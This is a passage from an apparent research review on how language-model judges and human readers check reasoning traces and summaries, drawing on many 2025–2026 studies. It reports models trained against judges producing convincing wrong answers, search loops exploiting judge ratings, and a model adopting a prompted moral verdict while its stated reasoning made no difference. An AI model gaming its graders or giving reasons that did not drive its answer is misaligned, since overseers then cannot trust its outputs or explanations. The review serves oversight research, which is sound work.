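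Inserting the statements had more effect than making them false. When one of the four statements at the start was false, GPT-4o's pass rate fell further, from 18.4% to 13.4%, but adding more falsehoods did not lower it steadily. This is weak evidence about whether judges notice false steps in an argument, because the inserted statements, such as one about the number of bones in the human body, have nothing to do with the questions.

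Statements at the start lowered pass rates more than the same statements at the end. Tu and colleagues compare this to a human reader who distrusts a whole argument after finding an early mistake. A judge might also take an opening about the Earth's orbit as a sign that the response answers a different question. If judges do give more weight to the opening, they could miss errors late in a long trace, but the experiment didn't test real reasoning errors or insertions in the middle.

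### Judges that reason before the verdict

The judges in the Tu experiment had to answer in one word, which left them little room to check a calculation. Claude rejected about a third of the correct GSM8K answers when it saw them without the reasoning trace, although GSM8K consists of grade-school problems. Judges that can work through the question first might depend less on the trace.

Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, ran a similar comparison on questions about images. They kept the image, question and answer fixed and varied the explanation. The explanations were much shorter than a reasoning model's trace. When the 14 judges also saw the step-by-step explanation that a model wrote with its answer, they rejected fewer wrong answers (28.6% on average, down from 42.4%) and fewer right ones (11.7%, down from 23.3%). Explanations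 that used persuasion techniques had about the same effect as plain ones.

Signal detection theory can separate leniency from loss of skill. Let W be the share of wrong answers that a judge rejects, R the share of right answers that it rejects, and z the function that converts a proportion to its point on a standard normal curve. Discriminability is d′ = z(W) − z(R), and the criterion is c = ½[z(W) + z(R)], which is lower for a more lenient judge. In the image experiment, step-by-step explanations lowered c by 0.45 on average and had no clear effect on d′, so the judges had become more willing to accept any answer, right or wrong. Qwen3-8B's verdicts on Natural Questions give a d′ of about 1.0 without the trace and 0.65 with it, so that judge became both more lenient and worse at telling right answers from wrong ones.

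The explanation had this effect only when it fit the question. Generic text made judges slightly stricter, and an explanation taken from another question raised the rejection rate for right answers by 31 points. In the insertion experiment, text that didn't belong also led to rejections.

When Cai and colleagues let judges reason before the verdict or use numerical scales, explanations still raised the ratings of wrong answers by 0.08 to 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with about 0.14 in the main experiment. Being able to answer the question didn't fully protect judges either. They answered 93% of a set of easy questions correctly by themselves, yet persuasive explanations lowered the share of wrong answers they rejected from 84% to 77%. Two of the 14 judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, did not become more lenient in the main experiment, though Luna did on a second dataset.

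A judge can reject far more wrong answers when it has to write down its own answer first than when it is only told to solve the problem. Zhou (2026) tested this on GSM8K in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, using wrong answers and short traces from a model that had been rewarded in training when the judge accepted its answers. A Qwen3-4B judge that was told to solve the problem itself before scoring still accepted 71.9% of the wrong answers. When it had to write its answer before any comparison, and could accept only a match, it accepted 1.2%. The judge could see the candidate's answer and trace in both cases.

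Under the matching rule, a judge that works independently of the candidate accepts a wrong answer only when it makes the same mistake, so its rate of accepting wrong answers can't exceed its own error rate, which was about 7% here. Some of the improvement may come from a larger token limit, since the ordinary judge could write only 256 tokens and Zhou gave solve-first judges far more in some experiments. Cai and colleagues also asked judges to answer first, but this raised rejection of wrong answers by only 13% relative to the explanations alone. Their questions were much harder for the judges, with 52% answered correctly on average.

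Trying to solve the problem first doesn't help a judge that can't solve it. In a coding experiment, Zhou had judges choose among 16 programs per problem and measured how far the pass rate a judge gave its chosen program exceeded the true rate. Solving first reduced this gap from 0.38 to 0.23 for a judge with 8 billion parameters but widened it from 0.59 to 0.64 for one with 1.7 billion, whose own programs were mostly wrong.

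Gozel (2026), in *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors*, found the same limit with a much stronger judge, Claude Opus 4.8. A search loop generated 96 programs per run and kept those that scored best on a mix of visible tests and the judge's rating. On a task about merging intervals, 90 and 93 programs in two runs scored highly but failed hidden tests. When the judge solved the task itself before rating the programs, none did. On a task about parsing durations, the judge's own solution was wrong, and the number of high-scoring programs that failed hidden tests rose from 37 and 41 to 50 and 75 when the judge solved the task first.

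The study covers only four small tasks, and the good result on intervals may be partly due to luck, because the judge solved that task in only one of three separate attempts. Gozel also examined 24 default judge prompts from eight widely used evaluation frameworks. None required the judge to commit to an answer first, and nine instructed it to work through the problem with the candidate's answer already visible, much like the prompt that failed in Zhou's experiment.

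Reasoning also seems to help large judges more than small ones. *Aletheia* (2026), which trained verifiers for code, found that the benefit of reasoning before the verdict grew with model size. Only large verifiers with a generous reasoning budget resisted misleading changes to the text.

### The effect of length alone

These experiments don't show whether a judge would react differently to a longer version of the same trace. Any difference in length between DeepSeek's and Qwen's traces comes with differences in content and style, and the insertions were always four sentences long.

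In *Advancing Multimodal Judge Models through a Capability-Oriented Benchmark and MCTS-Driven Data Generation*, Chen, Yao and colleagues (2026) built 1,610 pairs of responses to image questions in which one response is much longer than the other, including pairs that set a bare correct answer against a long, incorrect argument. They report a length-related bias even in proprietary models such as the GPT series. But the two responses in a pair come from different attempts or different models, so the longer one may also be better written or contain a more tempting mistake.

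With ordinary responses, judges differ in whether they prefer longer or shorter text. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), three of five judges preferred padded responses, a Claude model slightly preferred the shorter ones, and GPT-4o was close to neutral. All five usually chose the longer response when the shorter one was incomplete.

*Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?* (2026) rewrote reasoning traces to be more or less verbose and checked that their reasoning content stayed the same. It used these versions to study how well models solve problems, and found that the verbose ones helped only modestly. Giving the same pairs to judges would show whether wordiness alone makes them more likely to accept an answer.

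### When to hide the trace and when to show it

Hiding the trace makes most sense when the answer is short, the judge can solve the problem itself, and nobody needs to know how the model reached the answer. The judge can then compare the answer with its own, and the trace would mainly give it reasons to be lenient. *Competence, Not Accuracy* (2026) models every judge without an answer key as solving the problem again, and therefore as able to grade only what it could have answered. Hiding the trace also prevents the judge from rejecting a correct answer because the trace is invalid, which is a risk on hard problems, where correct answers often come with invalid traces.

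A verifier that uses a model's internal activations may also do better without the full trace. *HSRM* (2026) trained such a verifier to distinguish right from wrong answers by Qwen3-4B. It scored 0.884 with only the answer's activations and 0.672 when those from the whole trace were added (chance is 0.5). This supports skipping most of the trace's activations, but it doesn't show that the verifier can do without the trace's content. The model produces the answer's activations after processing the trace, so they may contain a condensed version of it.

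Showing the reasoning makes more sense when the judge can't solve the problem but may be able to check someone else's steps. Pandit and colleagues had three frontier models check their own solutions to olympiad-style problems. On nearly every problem, the share of steps that a model judged correctly was higher than the share it had written correctly. If a model had approved every step, the two shares would have been equal, so the models must have rejected more wrong steps than correct ones. When the task is to write a proof, the judge has to see the reasoning because the proof is the answer.

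These solutions had about nine steps, though, and the case for showing a judge the trace weakens as the trace gets longer and the model that wrote it gets stronger relative to the judge. Weak judges did worse when shown Qwen3-8B's traces, and even strong judges did worse when shown DeepSeek's. People can also be swayed. In *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025), model-written arguments shifted both human and model ratings of how plausible an answer was.

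A judge could also write its own answer first and read the trace only if the two answers differ. The judge might then learn from the trace which answer is wrong, and it would skip most traces that lead to answers it can confirm. None of these studies tested this procedure, and it would miss any mistake that the judge and the model share. It is cheap to test whether a judge is good enough to answer first. Gozel asked each judge to solve the four coding tasks three times and ran the solutions against the hidden tests, which cost about 15 pence for the more expensive judge.

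## How well people find errors in reasoning traces

Most experiments with human readers use texts far shorter than a reasoning trace, so they mainly show how well people do when checking is easy. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) asked 50 students to look for planted errors in solutions of about four steps. Studies that used full reasoning traces have mostly measured how well people judge the answer, not how well they find errors in the trace.

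### One planted error in four steps

Lim and colleagues had GPT-5 solve the same problems in six formats. Plain chain-of-thought lists the steps in order, while Plan-and-Solve states a plan and carries it out. Least-to-Most answers a series of smaller questions, and Buffer of Thoughts applies a general template to the problem. Self-consistency shows several attempts with a majority vote, and the last format gives a direct answer.

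The researchers kept only the 27 out of 140 problems that GPT-5 got right in every format. They then planted one error, either a wrong calculation or a false premise, in solutions to nine of these. For the error-finding task, each student saw one problem in all six formats, with some solutions sound and others faulty. For each solution, the student picked the wrong step, "No error" or "I cannot determine".

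| Format | Faulty solutions flagged | Correct step, among those naming a step | Correct step, all faulty solutions | False alarms on sound solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain chain-of-thought | 22 of 24 | 95.5% | 88% | 7.7% (2 of 26) |
| Least-to-Most | 24 of 26 | 90.5% | 73% | 20.8% (5 of 24) |
| Self-consistency | 43 of 46 | 73.2% | 65% | 12.5% (13 of 104) |
| Direct answer | 25 of 26 | 60.0% | 58% | 12.5% (3 of 24) |
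| Plan-and-Solve | 23 of 24 | 57.1% | 50% | 19.2% (5 of 26) |
| Buffer of Thoughts | 26 of 27 | 52.2% | 44% | 17.4% (4 of 23) |

Students noticed 92% to 96% of the faulty solutions in every format, but how often they found the step with the error varied widely. The third column gives the paper's localization rates, which leave out students who chose "I cannot determine" or missed the error. The fourth column includes those students.

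Plan-and-Solve was the most popular format, with 13 votes to 11 each for plain chain-of-thought and Least-to-Most. Its false-alarm rate was higher than plain chain-of-thought's, but the difference is only three responses and could easily be chance (p ≈ 0.42 by Fisher's exact test). The gap in finding the right step is less likely to be chance (p ≈ 0.004), but the layout may not be the cause. Each format used a different prompt, so the wording, length and position of the error also varied. None of the 12 students who found the Plan-and-Solve error classified it correctly, compared with 10 of 21 for plain chain-of-thought, so the planted errors may have been more confusing in Plan-and-Solve.

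Real checking is probably harder than this task. Students saw several versions of one problem, so a faulty solution could stand out because it disagreed with the others. The researchers had also chosen errors that each belonged to a single step. But the students came from ordinary classes, and experts might do better.

Across all formats, students raised false alarms on 14% of the sound solutions, counting "I cannot determine" as an alarm. If the risk of a false alarm were independent and equal at every step, it would be about 4% per step, and fewer than one in fifty sound 100-step traces would pass. People's mistakes are probably correlated, so more would pass.

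Crowdworkers had a similar false-alarm rate in *Critical or Compliant?*, which asked 800 people to judge one short explanation each. The explanations justified a moral verdict on an image and a short text.

| Explanation | Share flagged as containing an error |
|---|---|
| Clean | 15.5% |
| Missing premise or inference | 39.4% |
| Invented detail | 66.3% |
| Contradiction | 69.0% |

These rates give a discriminability, d′, of about 1.5 for contradictions but only 0.75 for omissions. People were also less likely to flag an error when they agreed with the verdict, and confident wording made them flag fewer errors. Omissions could be especially hard to spot in a long trace, because the reader has to remember whether an earlier step established the missing premise.

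### Changing only the display

In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 125 undergraduates to one of four displays that presented the same reasoning steps differently. Each student checked ten explanations of grade-school problems, with four to seven steps each, and tried to locate any error.

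| Display | Correct verdicts | Correct step identified | Seconds per explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 |
| Interactive text | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 |
| Interactive pseudo-code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 |
| Interactive graph | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 |

All three interactive displays beat plain text on both measures of accuracy. The differences in time between pairs of displays were not statistically significant. The interactive versions also had a summary of the problem, color-coded variables and playback controls, so the study can't show which feature helped.

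The paper reports the same overall test result, H(3) = 13.12, for verdicts, error location and time, so at least two of these are probably misprints. The separate comparisons between displays do have different values.

Nine of the ten explanations contained an error. A student who rejected all ten would have scored 90%, higher than the average for any display. Because each student had only one chance to raise a false alarm, the study mostly measures how many errors people catch.

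Students reading plain text spent roughly 12 seconds per step. At that speed, a 154-step trace would take half an hour and a 380-step trace about 75 minutes. Competition mathematics would presumably take longer per step, and readers of long traces would also have to go back to earlier steps.

### Reading traces from a reasoning model

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, gave people complete traces from DeepSeek R1 for problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Participants were high-school graduates, who knew some of the science but probably couldn't solve the problems themselves. Each judged eight answers, half of them wrong, and earned 25 cents per correct verdict. One group of 25 saw only the answers, and another group of 25 also saw the traces.

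Palod and colleagues conclude that traces increase acceptance whether or not the answer is right. Their precision and recall figures, converted into acceptance rates, don't fully support this:

| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 61% | 53% | 53.8% |
| Answer and trace | 76% | 55% | 60.4% |
| Answer with arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 60.4% |

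People who saw the trace accepted right answers 15 points more often and wrong answers only two points more often. The weak model judges that Tu and colleagues tested, by contrast, accepted many more wrong answers after seeing a trace. But each group of people judged only about 100 wrong answers, so the true increase for people could be considerably larger than two points. Even with the trace, people accepted more than half of the wrong answers.

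Participants probably didn't read the traces in full. The researchers expected the session to last about 20 minutes, which leaves at most two and a half minutes per problem. The average DeltaBench trace is 4,418 tokens long and would take over ten minutes to read at an ordinary speed. If the traces in this experiment were of similar length, the results show how well people judge answers when they skim. Participants also judged only the answer, so we don't know whether those who rejected a wrong answer had found the mistake in the trace.

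Chen, Sritharan and colleagues (2026), in *When the Chain Breaks*, asked nine experienced users to find the errors in a trace and describe what made this difficult. Several complained about length and repetition. Four said they couldn't connect premises to conclusions when the model corrected itself or changed direction. The nine users also looked for errors in different places, such as the initial plan, key assumptions or passages where the model repeated itself. These findings are the users' impressions, and the paper doesn't report how many errors the users found.

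Other studies suggest that the difficulty depends on the trace and the question. In *ReTrace* (2025), participants with the raw trace correctly judged 17 of 18 answers to easy questions. *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025) found that R1's traces were more mentally taxing than correct traces generated by an algorithm.

### Testing length directly

No published experiment appears to have given people longer and shorter versions of the same reasoning trace and measured both the errors they caught and their false alarms. So it is still unknown whether length itself makes traces harder for people to check.

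The closest experiment is by Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*. They had 24 professionals judge 15 model responses to critical-thinking questions, of which eight were correct and seven had a wrong conclusion. They divided the responses into three groups by word count and estimated how often people would reject each kind.

| Length | Wrong responses rejected (95% interval) | Correct responses rejected (95% interval) |
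|---|---|---|
| Short | 24.5% (13–42) | 28.5% (15–47) |
| Medium | 54.2% (36–71) | 18.9% (12–28) |
| Long | 30.7% (17–49) | 20.5% (7–46) |

People did best on medium-length responses. With short ones, they rejected correct responses about as often as wrong ones. But each question had a response of only one length, and there were only seven wrong responses across the three groups, so one unusually hard question could have a large effect on the pattern. The researchers had changed only the conclusions, so participants could catch an error by noticing that the conclusion didn't match the reasoning, without finding a faulty step.

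The longest response had 150 words, or roughly 200 tokens, which is about 1% of the length of R1-0528's average trace on competition mathematics. Even a clear result at this length would be weak evidence about full traces.

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, prompted models to write explanations at three lengths and with three levels of expressed certainty. Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers, even when the answers were no more accurate, and did not help people tell right answers from wrong ones. If longer reasoning traces had the same effect, readers would be more willing to accept them but no better at judging whether they were correct. However, the explanations in this study were short and had none of the false starts and corrections of a reasoning trace.

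### Which earlier step made a difference

Someone tracing the source of an error may also want to know which earlier step led the model to write a later one. *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg, 2025) tested whether people can tell this by reading the trace.

They used traces that DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B wrote for 15 grade-school problems. For a chosen sentence, they removed one earlier sentence at a time, kept the rest, and had the model write the chosen sentence again. If the meaning changed substantially, they counted the chosen sentence as depending on the removed one. They switched off random sampling, so chance variation in the model's output could not explain the change.

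Eighty people with university degrees then answered 50 multiple-choice questions. Each question listed four earlier sentences, only one of which had made a difference, and showed the beginning of the sentence the model wrote without that one. The average score was 29.0%, compared with 25% for guessing, and nobody scored above 48%. People spent 52 seconds per question on average, and those who took longer on a question were no more likely to get it right.

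Accuracy was 37.8% on R1's traces and 20.9% on Qwen3's, which is below chance. At least half the readers chose the same option on 25 of the 50 questions, but the most popular choice on those questions was right only 40% of the time according to the paper's main text, or 42% according to its abstract.

In one example, James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the chosen sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters." The correct option is "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." Without that sentence, the model went on to consider what it should find first. A reader might pick the earlier sentence that restates the distances, but removing it made no such difference, presumably because the model could still read the distance in the question.

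Someone checking the argument would be right to pick the restatement, because it supports the claim about 60 metres. The low scores therefore show that people can't reliably tell from the text what caused the model to write a sentence, not that they can't follow the mathematics. This limitation matters more for judging faithfulness than for checking whether a step is valid.

### Annotators' time and agreement

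Expert annotators have more time and training than most participants in these experiments, but careful checking still takes them a long time. The mathematicians who labelled *Hard2Verify* spent over 500 hours on 1,860 steps, or about 16 minutes per step. At that rate, checking a 154-step trace would take 41 hours. DeltaBench reduced the work by asking annotators to judge sections instead of single steps.

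Annotators of LongRCA Bench spent only about 15 seconds per step on a typical agent run. They had to find one critical error, not label every step, but they can't have examined each step as closely as the mathematicians did. Two annotators often chose different steps, as experts did even on the short solutions in *ProcessBench*.

People agree much more when they only have to confirm a particular error. The validators in *Critical or Compliant?* knew which kind of error the researchers had tried to plant in each explanation, and their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.84. The students in the study by Lim and colleagues barely agreed on which step led most directly to the answer, though they had only about four steps to choose from. Their Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa, ranged from 0.11 to 0.37 across the formats.

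People could therefore find it easier to confirm an error that a model grader has named than to search a whole trace for one. But nearly all the errors the validators looked for were real, so their agreement is weak evidence about whether people would reject a grader's false alarms. A grader is likely to raise many of these on a long trace.

### When errors are rare

These experiments may overestimate how many errors people would catch in everyday checking, because errors were common in all of them. Students in the six-format study judged solutions of which about 43% were faulty. Half the answers were faulty in the study by Palod and colleagues, and 90% of the explanations were in the study by Zhou and colleagues. Someone reviewing a reliable model's traces might read many sound ones before reaching an error that matters.

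Psychologists have studied a similar problem in visual search, where people look for targets such as weapons in X-ray images of bags. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner showed in 2005 that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes a simulated baggage-screening task in which the miss rate was four times as high when targets appeared in 1% of trials as when they appeared in 50%. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, untrained people can miss 40% or more of targets that appear in at most 10% of trials. Training doesn't remove the effect, and *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites evidence of it in radiologists and airport screeners.

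Attention also tends to decline over a long watch, as Norman Mackworth found in the 1940s when he had people monitor a clock-like display for hours. Such lapses may help explain why people miss rare targets. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials, and they attribute most misses of rare targets to wandering attention. But wandering attention can't be the whole explanation, because in *Target-rate effect in continuous visual search*, people who looked for two kinds of target at once missed the rarer kind more often, and a general lapse of attention should affect both.

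The same thing may happen when people read reasoning traces, but this is an inference. Reading differs from scanning an image because a wrong step can lead to later contradictions, which give the reader another chance to notice it. Errors are also not always rare within a trace, since failed traces often contain several. The comparison fits best when a reviewer reads mostly sound traces and the occasional bad one has a single consequential mistake.

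If the effect does carry over, telling reviewers to slow down or work in pairs may not help much. Wolfe and colleagues tried both in visual search, along with five other remedies. Detection improved only when they inserted bursts of trials with frequent targets and told people whether they had answered correctly. For reasoning traces, the equivalent would be to give reviewers regular batches with known errors and show them what they missed. But in visual search, the bursts and feedback also increased false alarms, which are already a problem on long traces.

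## What summaries and selective reading leave out

If people tire of long traces and miss rare errors, they could instead read a summary, or only the steps that a model has picked out as important. Both approaches depend on choosing the right steps, usually from the text alone. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, tested whether the text shows which steps changed the answer. They found that it does so only partly, and least when the answer is correct.

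### Measuring what a step changes

Their opening example comes from a long response to a competition geometry problem. At step 220, the model writes that it may have made an error in the problem setup and checks again. At step 305, it writes that the error may be in the coordinates of point A. The first recheck did not affect the answer, but the second uncovered a sign error and raised the probability of the model's final answer from about 52% to about 94%. A careful reader might notice that the second recheck names a specific possible source of error, but a short summary would probably describe both as "rechecked the setup" or omit them.

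Du and colleagues measure the effect of a step by its advantage, a quantity borrowed from reinforcement learning. Let s be the problem plus the trace so far, and let a be the next step. V(s) is the probability that the model, continuing from s, ends with the answer it originally gave. Q(s, a) is the same probability when the model continues from a point just after step a. The advantage is the difference:

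A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

For the recheck at step 305, this is 0.94 − 0.52 = 0.42. The target can also be the correct answer, but most of the results use the model's answer because the aim is to find out what led to it.

To estimate these probabilities, the researchers cut the response after each step, let the model continue 50 times, and counted how often it reached the same answer. When the true probability is 50%, the difference between two estimates has a standard error of 10 percentage points. Testing each step separately would therefore produce many false positives in a response with hundreds of steps, so the researchers looked for lasting jumps in the series of estimates. They call a step consequential if they were at least 95% certain that it changed the probability by more than 10 points. A run of steps that each added three or four points could therefore decide the answer even though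 none of them would count as consequential.

The experiments used Qwen3 models and 180 mathematics problems, with ten responses to each problem. Most of the results below come from the smallest model (1.7 billion parameters) with its thinking mode off. Its responses have dozens of steps, sometimes more than 100, and are closer to written solutions than to full reasoning traces. On the main test problems, 1.8% of the steps were consequential. The share was even lower with thinking mode on, when responses have hundreds of steps and sometimes over a thousand.

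### Picking the steps from the text

So a very short summary could, in principle, include every step that changed the answer. To test whether a model could find those steps, Du and colleagues asked four Qwen judges to rate each step's advantage from the text. They also trained critics, here models that score each step, on responses whose advantages they had already measured.

The researchers scored the rankings by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is high when the consequential steps come near the top. A random ranking scores about 0.02. Even a perfect judge could not score 1, because the labels are estimates from random samples. They therefore calculated a noise ceiling by using half of the samples to predict the labels derived from the other half.

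The best untrained judge scored about a ninth of the noise ceiling on the main test problems and a sixth on problems from a separate competition. Training helped much more with wrong answers than with right ones:

| | Responses with a wrong answer | Responses with a right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Trained critics, area under the curve | 0.28–0.30 | 0.065–0.10 |
| Noise ceiling | about 0.6 | 0.51–0.64 |
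| Consequential steps among the critics' top 0.5% | 55–60% | 8–16% |
| Noise ceiling for the top 0.5% | 61–62% | 72% |

The last two rows resemble selective reading, in which someone reads only the steps a critic ranks highest. In wrong responses, the stronger critics' top picks were about as good as the labels allow. But the picks cover only 0.5% of the steps, so if 2% of the steps are consequential, even perfect picks would include only a quarter of them. At the critics' precision, the picks would include about 14% of the consequential steps in wrong responses and 2% to 4% in right ones.

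The better result on wrong responses may also be partly due to an easy cue. In those responses, the step that states the final answer is often consequential, so a critic can do well by flagging it. Flagging that step would not help someone find the cause of the mistake.

Stronger judges might do better, since the untrained ones improved with size and the largest had only 32 billion parameters. But the trained critics hardly improved with size, which may mean the text contains little more to find. Levy and colleagues found that people had similar difficulty when they tried to pick the earlier sentence that had shaped a later one.

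### Consequential steps and necessary steps

A step can be necessary to an argument without being consequential. Du and colleagues give the example of a model that always evaluates a logical expression correctly. Evaluating one part of the expression is a necessary step, because a different result there could make the answer wrong. But the step's advantage is zero, because the model would have evaluated that part correctly in any continuation.

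The invented trace for the fraction problem shows that the consequential steps can differ from the steps the answer depends on. The model misreads the question at step 2, flags the odd result at step 5, and sets up the right equation at step 6. If the model usually succeeds once it has reread the question, step 5 is consequential and step 6 is not, even though the argument for 14 depends on step 6 and not on step 5. One short summary is unlikely to serve both readers well, because someone checking whether the answer follows would want steps 6 and 7, while someone studying how the model nearly went wrong would want steps 2 and 5.

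The same distinction affects one of the paper's conclusions. With thinking mode on, the right answer was more likely than not at every step in 61% of responses, up from 24%. Du and colleagues take this to mean that the model has effectively solved more of the problems before it begins to write. But each continuation from the first step still includes all the reasoning that follows. A high probability at the start shows that the model reliably reaches the answer, but it may need the whole trace to do so. A summary of only the consequential steps could be empty for such a trace.

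A summary that attributes a reasoning model's wrong answer to a single step will often oversimplify. When the model gave a wrong answer with thinking on, the probability of that answer had risen gradually in 59% of responses and suddenly in 24%, where "suddenly" means that one step accounted for at least half of the rise. With thinking off, sudden rises were somewhat more common than gradual ones. These figures exclude traces with more than 600 steps.

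A summary can also describe a trace accurately and still mislead the reader about what produced the answer. Du and colleagues gave the thinking model 100 accounts of everyday moral conflicts, each written by someone most people considered to be in the wrong. When the prompt suggested that the writer was not in the wrong, the model reached that verdict 95% of the time, compared with 37% without the suggestion. The share of responses in which at least one reasoning step measurably affected the verdict fell from 58% to 15%. For most of the prompted responses, then, a good summary would present moral arguments as the model's reasons even though they made no measurable difference to its verdict.

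### Who shows summaries instead of traces

Users of many leading models can no longer choose between the raw trace and a summary. Chen and colleagues listed what seven developers showed in March 2026, both in their apps and through their APIs, the interfaces that other software uses to call a model. The table follows their list except for Anthropic's API, which they list as returning raw reasoning. For that entry, the table follows Anthropic's documentation.

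| Developer | Through the API | In the app |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Summary | Summary |
| Google | Summary | Summary |
| Anthropic | Summary or no text | Summary |
| xAI | No text | Summary |
| DeepSeek, Qwen, Mistral | Raw trace | Raw trace |

Anthropic's *Thinking*, the documentation page for the reasoning feature of its Claude models, states that no setting returns the raw trace. A different model writes a summary of the trace, and the model that did the reasoning never receives this summary, so it cannot correct a misleading one. On recent models, including Claude Opus 5.5, the API returns no reasoning text unless the developer asks for the summary. Anthropic's *extended thinking*, a version of the documentation from October 2025, states that Claude Sonnet 3.7 still returned its full reasoning, while the Claude 4 models returned a summary.

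Anthropic says that its summaries preserve the key ideas and that withholding the full text prevents misuse. In its example, the model is asked for the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462, and the summary lists three divisions and the result, 21, with no false starts. The reader can't tell whether the full trace was equally direct or the model tried something else first. Because Anthropic charges for the full reasoning, a user can get some idea of how much is missing by subtracting the length of the answer from the billed output and comparing the rest with the length of the summary.

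OpenAI's developer guide, *Reasoning models*, describes the reasoning as internal. According to OpenAI documentation quoted in the company's developer forum thread *Why Does Reasoning Summaries Do This?*, the API returns summaries only on request. Their detail also depends on the model. A reply to JD42 in *'concise' reasoning summary returns null since March 27* quotes the guide as offering a "concise" summarizer for one model and a "detailed" one for another.

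Sometimes o3 also leaves out the summary entirely, particularly when the request includes tools, according to a reply, apparently from OpenAI staff, in *O3 model in API often omits reasoning summary despite reasoning.summary*. OpenAI was already improving this for newer models. If a current agent had the same problem, summaries would be missing from the runs in which the model takes actions.

Without a summary, the reader has only the final answer and any explanation that comes with it. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites research suggesting that internal traces may be more faithful than visible outputs, so the explanation may be a poorer guide than the trace. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (Panfilov, Schmotz et al., 2026) describes hidden traces as more detailed than the summaries that providers show.

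### What readers gain

People find summaries easier to read. In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, four groups of 25 people each rated one type of text. The first group read DeepSeek-R1's raw traces for questions about which events overlapped in time, and the second read GPT-4o-mini's summaries of those traces, each under 100 words. The third read traces that an algorithm had built from the relevant facts, and the fourth read explanations that GPT-4o-mini wrote afterwards. The table gives ratings out of five for three of the groups.

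| | Raw trace | Summary | Algorithm's trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I could follow each step in the reasoning without confusion" | 3.46 | 4.54 | 4.84 |
| No major gaps or missing steps | 3.33 | 4.54 | 4.72 |
| Mental demand | 4.65 | 2.87 | 2.31 |

The second row gives a reason to be cautious about such ratings. Readers of the summaries reported fewer gaps than readers of the raw traces, even though summaries leave things out, because readers of the summaries had no way to know what was missing. The paper tested for a statistically significant difference only between the raw traces and the algorithm's traces, and did not test the summaries.

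These ratings also can't show whether people would find errors, because GPT-4o-mini summarized only traces that had led to correct answers, and nobody had to judge an answer or find a faulty step.

*ReTrace* asked people to judge answers. It uses Gemini 2.5 Pro to divide an R1 trace into up to four phases, such as the initial solution and the rechecking, and to summarize each phase in a sentence. A reader can click on a phase to see its parts and then the original text. Eighteen people each read three traces, one as plain text, one as a set of nested blocks and one as a timeline.

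| | Plain text | Nested blocks | Timeline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judged the answer correctly | 17 of 18 | 17 of 18 | 16 of 18 |
| Found where the model became confident | 11 of 18 | 13 of 18 | 8 of 18 |
| Described the model's strategy (median, 0–2) | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Error in estimating the share of rechecking (median) | 14.6 points | 0.3 points | 0.3 points |
| Workload (median, lower is easier) | 20.5 | 12.5 | 15.0 |

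The displays made the traces less tiring to read and helped people describe what the model had done, but they didn't save a significant amount of time. The errors in the fourth row are very small because the displays showed the share of each phase. The questions were so easy that readers of the plain text made only one mistake in judging the answers, so the displays could hardly improve those judgments.

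Participants also rated the reasoning in the same traces as slightly more sound when it was shown in nested blocks (median 5 out of 5) than in plain text (median 4). The difference may be chance, but if a tidier display makes reasoning look sounder, it could make people more willing to accept a bad argument.

Chen and colleagues built ReasonDiag to help people find errors. It splits a trace into sentences and uses a language model to work out which earlier sentences each one depends on. It then checks factual claims against web searches and tests logical steps with a theorem prover. The reader sees a summary of each section and the suspected errors, with lines linking each error to the steps it affects, and can read the original text alongside.

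The researchers tested ReasonDiag's error detector on 13 DeltaBench traces with 1,171 checkable sentences, which they had relabelled so that errors the model later corrected would also count. The detector found 80% of the errors, but only 31% of its flags were right. GPT-5 with a simple yes-or-no prompt found fewer errors (66%), but more of its flags were right (43%), and it had a higher F1 score (0.47 compared with 0.39). About 44% of ReasonDiag's false alarms came from error propagation, in which a mistaken flag on an early step led the system to flag later steps that depended on it. These false alarms are easier to dismiss, because a reader who rejects the first one can often ignore the rest.

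Sixteen people then used ReasonDiag to examine two traces. They rated it 6.25 out of 7 for locating errors and 6.00 for judging correctness. Chen and colleagues conclude that it works better than reading plain text, but every participant used ReasonDiag, and the paper doesn't report how many errors they located correctly.

ReTrace and ReasonDiag also keep the original text available, so a reader who doubts a summary can check it. The method from LongRCA Bench uses summaries to find relevant steps and then retrieves the original records, which allows the same check. Users of Claude can't compare a summary with the original text, so even good results with ReTrace or ReasonDiag would not show that a summary works by itself.

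### How a summary can hide an error

A summary may leave out the step that was wrong. In some of the iGSM traces, the model calculated a wrong quantity and later multiplied it by zero, so the answer was still right. A summary that kept only the quantities behind the answer would omit the mistake. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) treats right answers with faulty reasoning as the most important case for monitoring, because a monitor that can check only conclusions passes all of them. A monitor that reads a summary without the faulty step has much the same problem.

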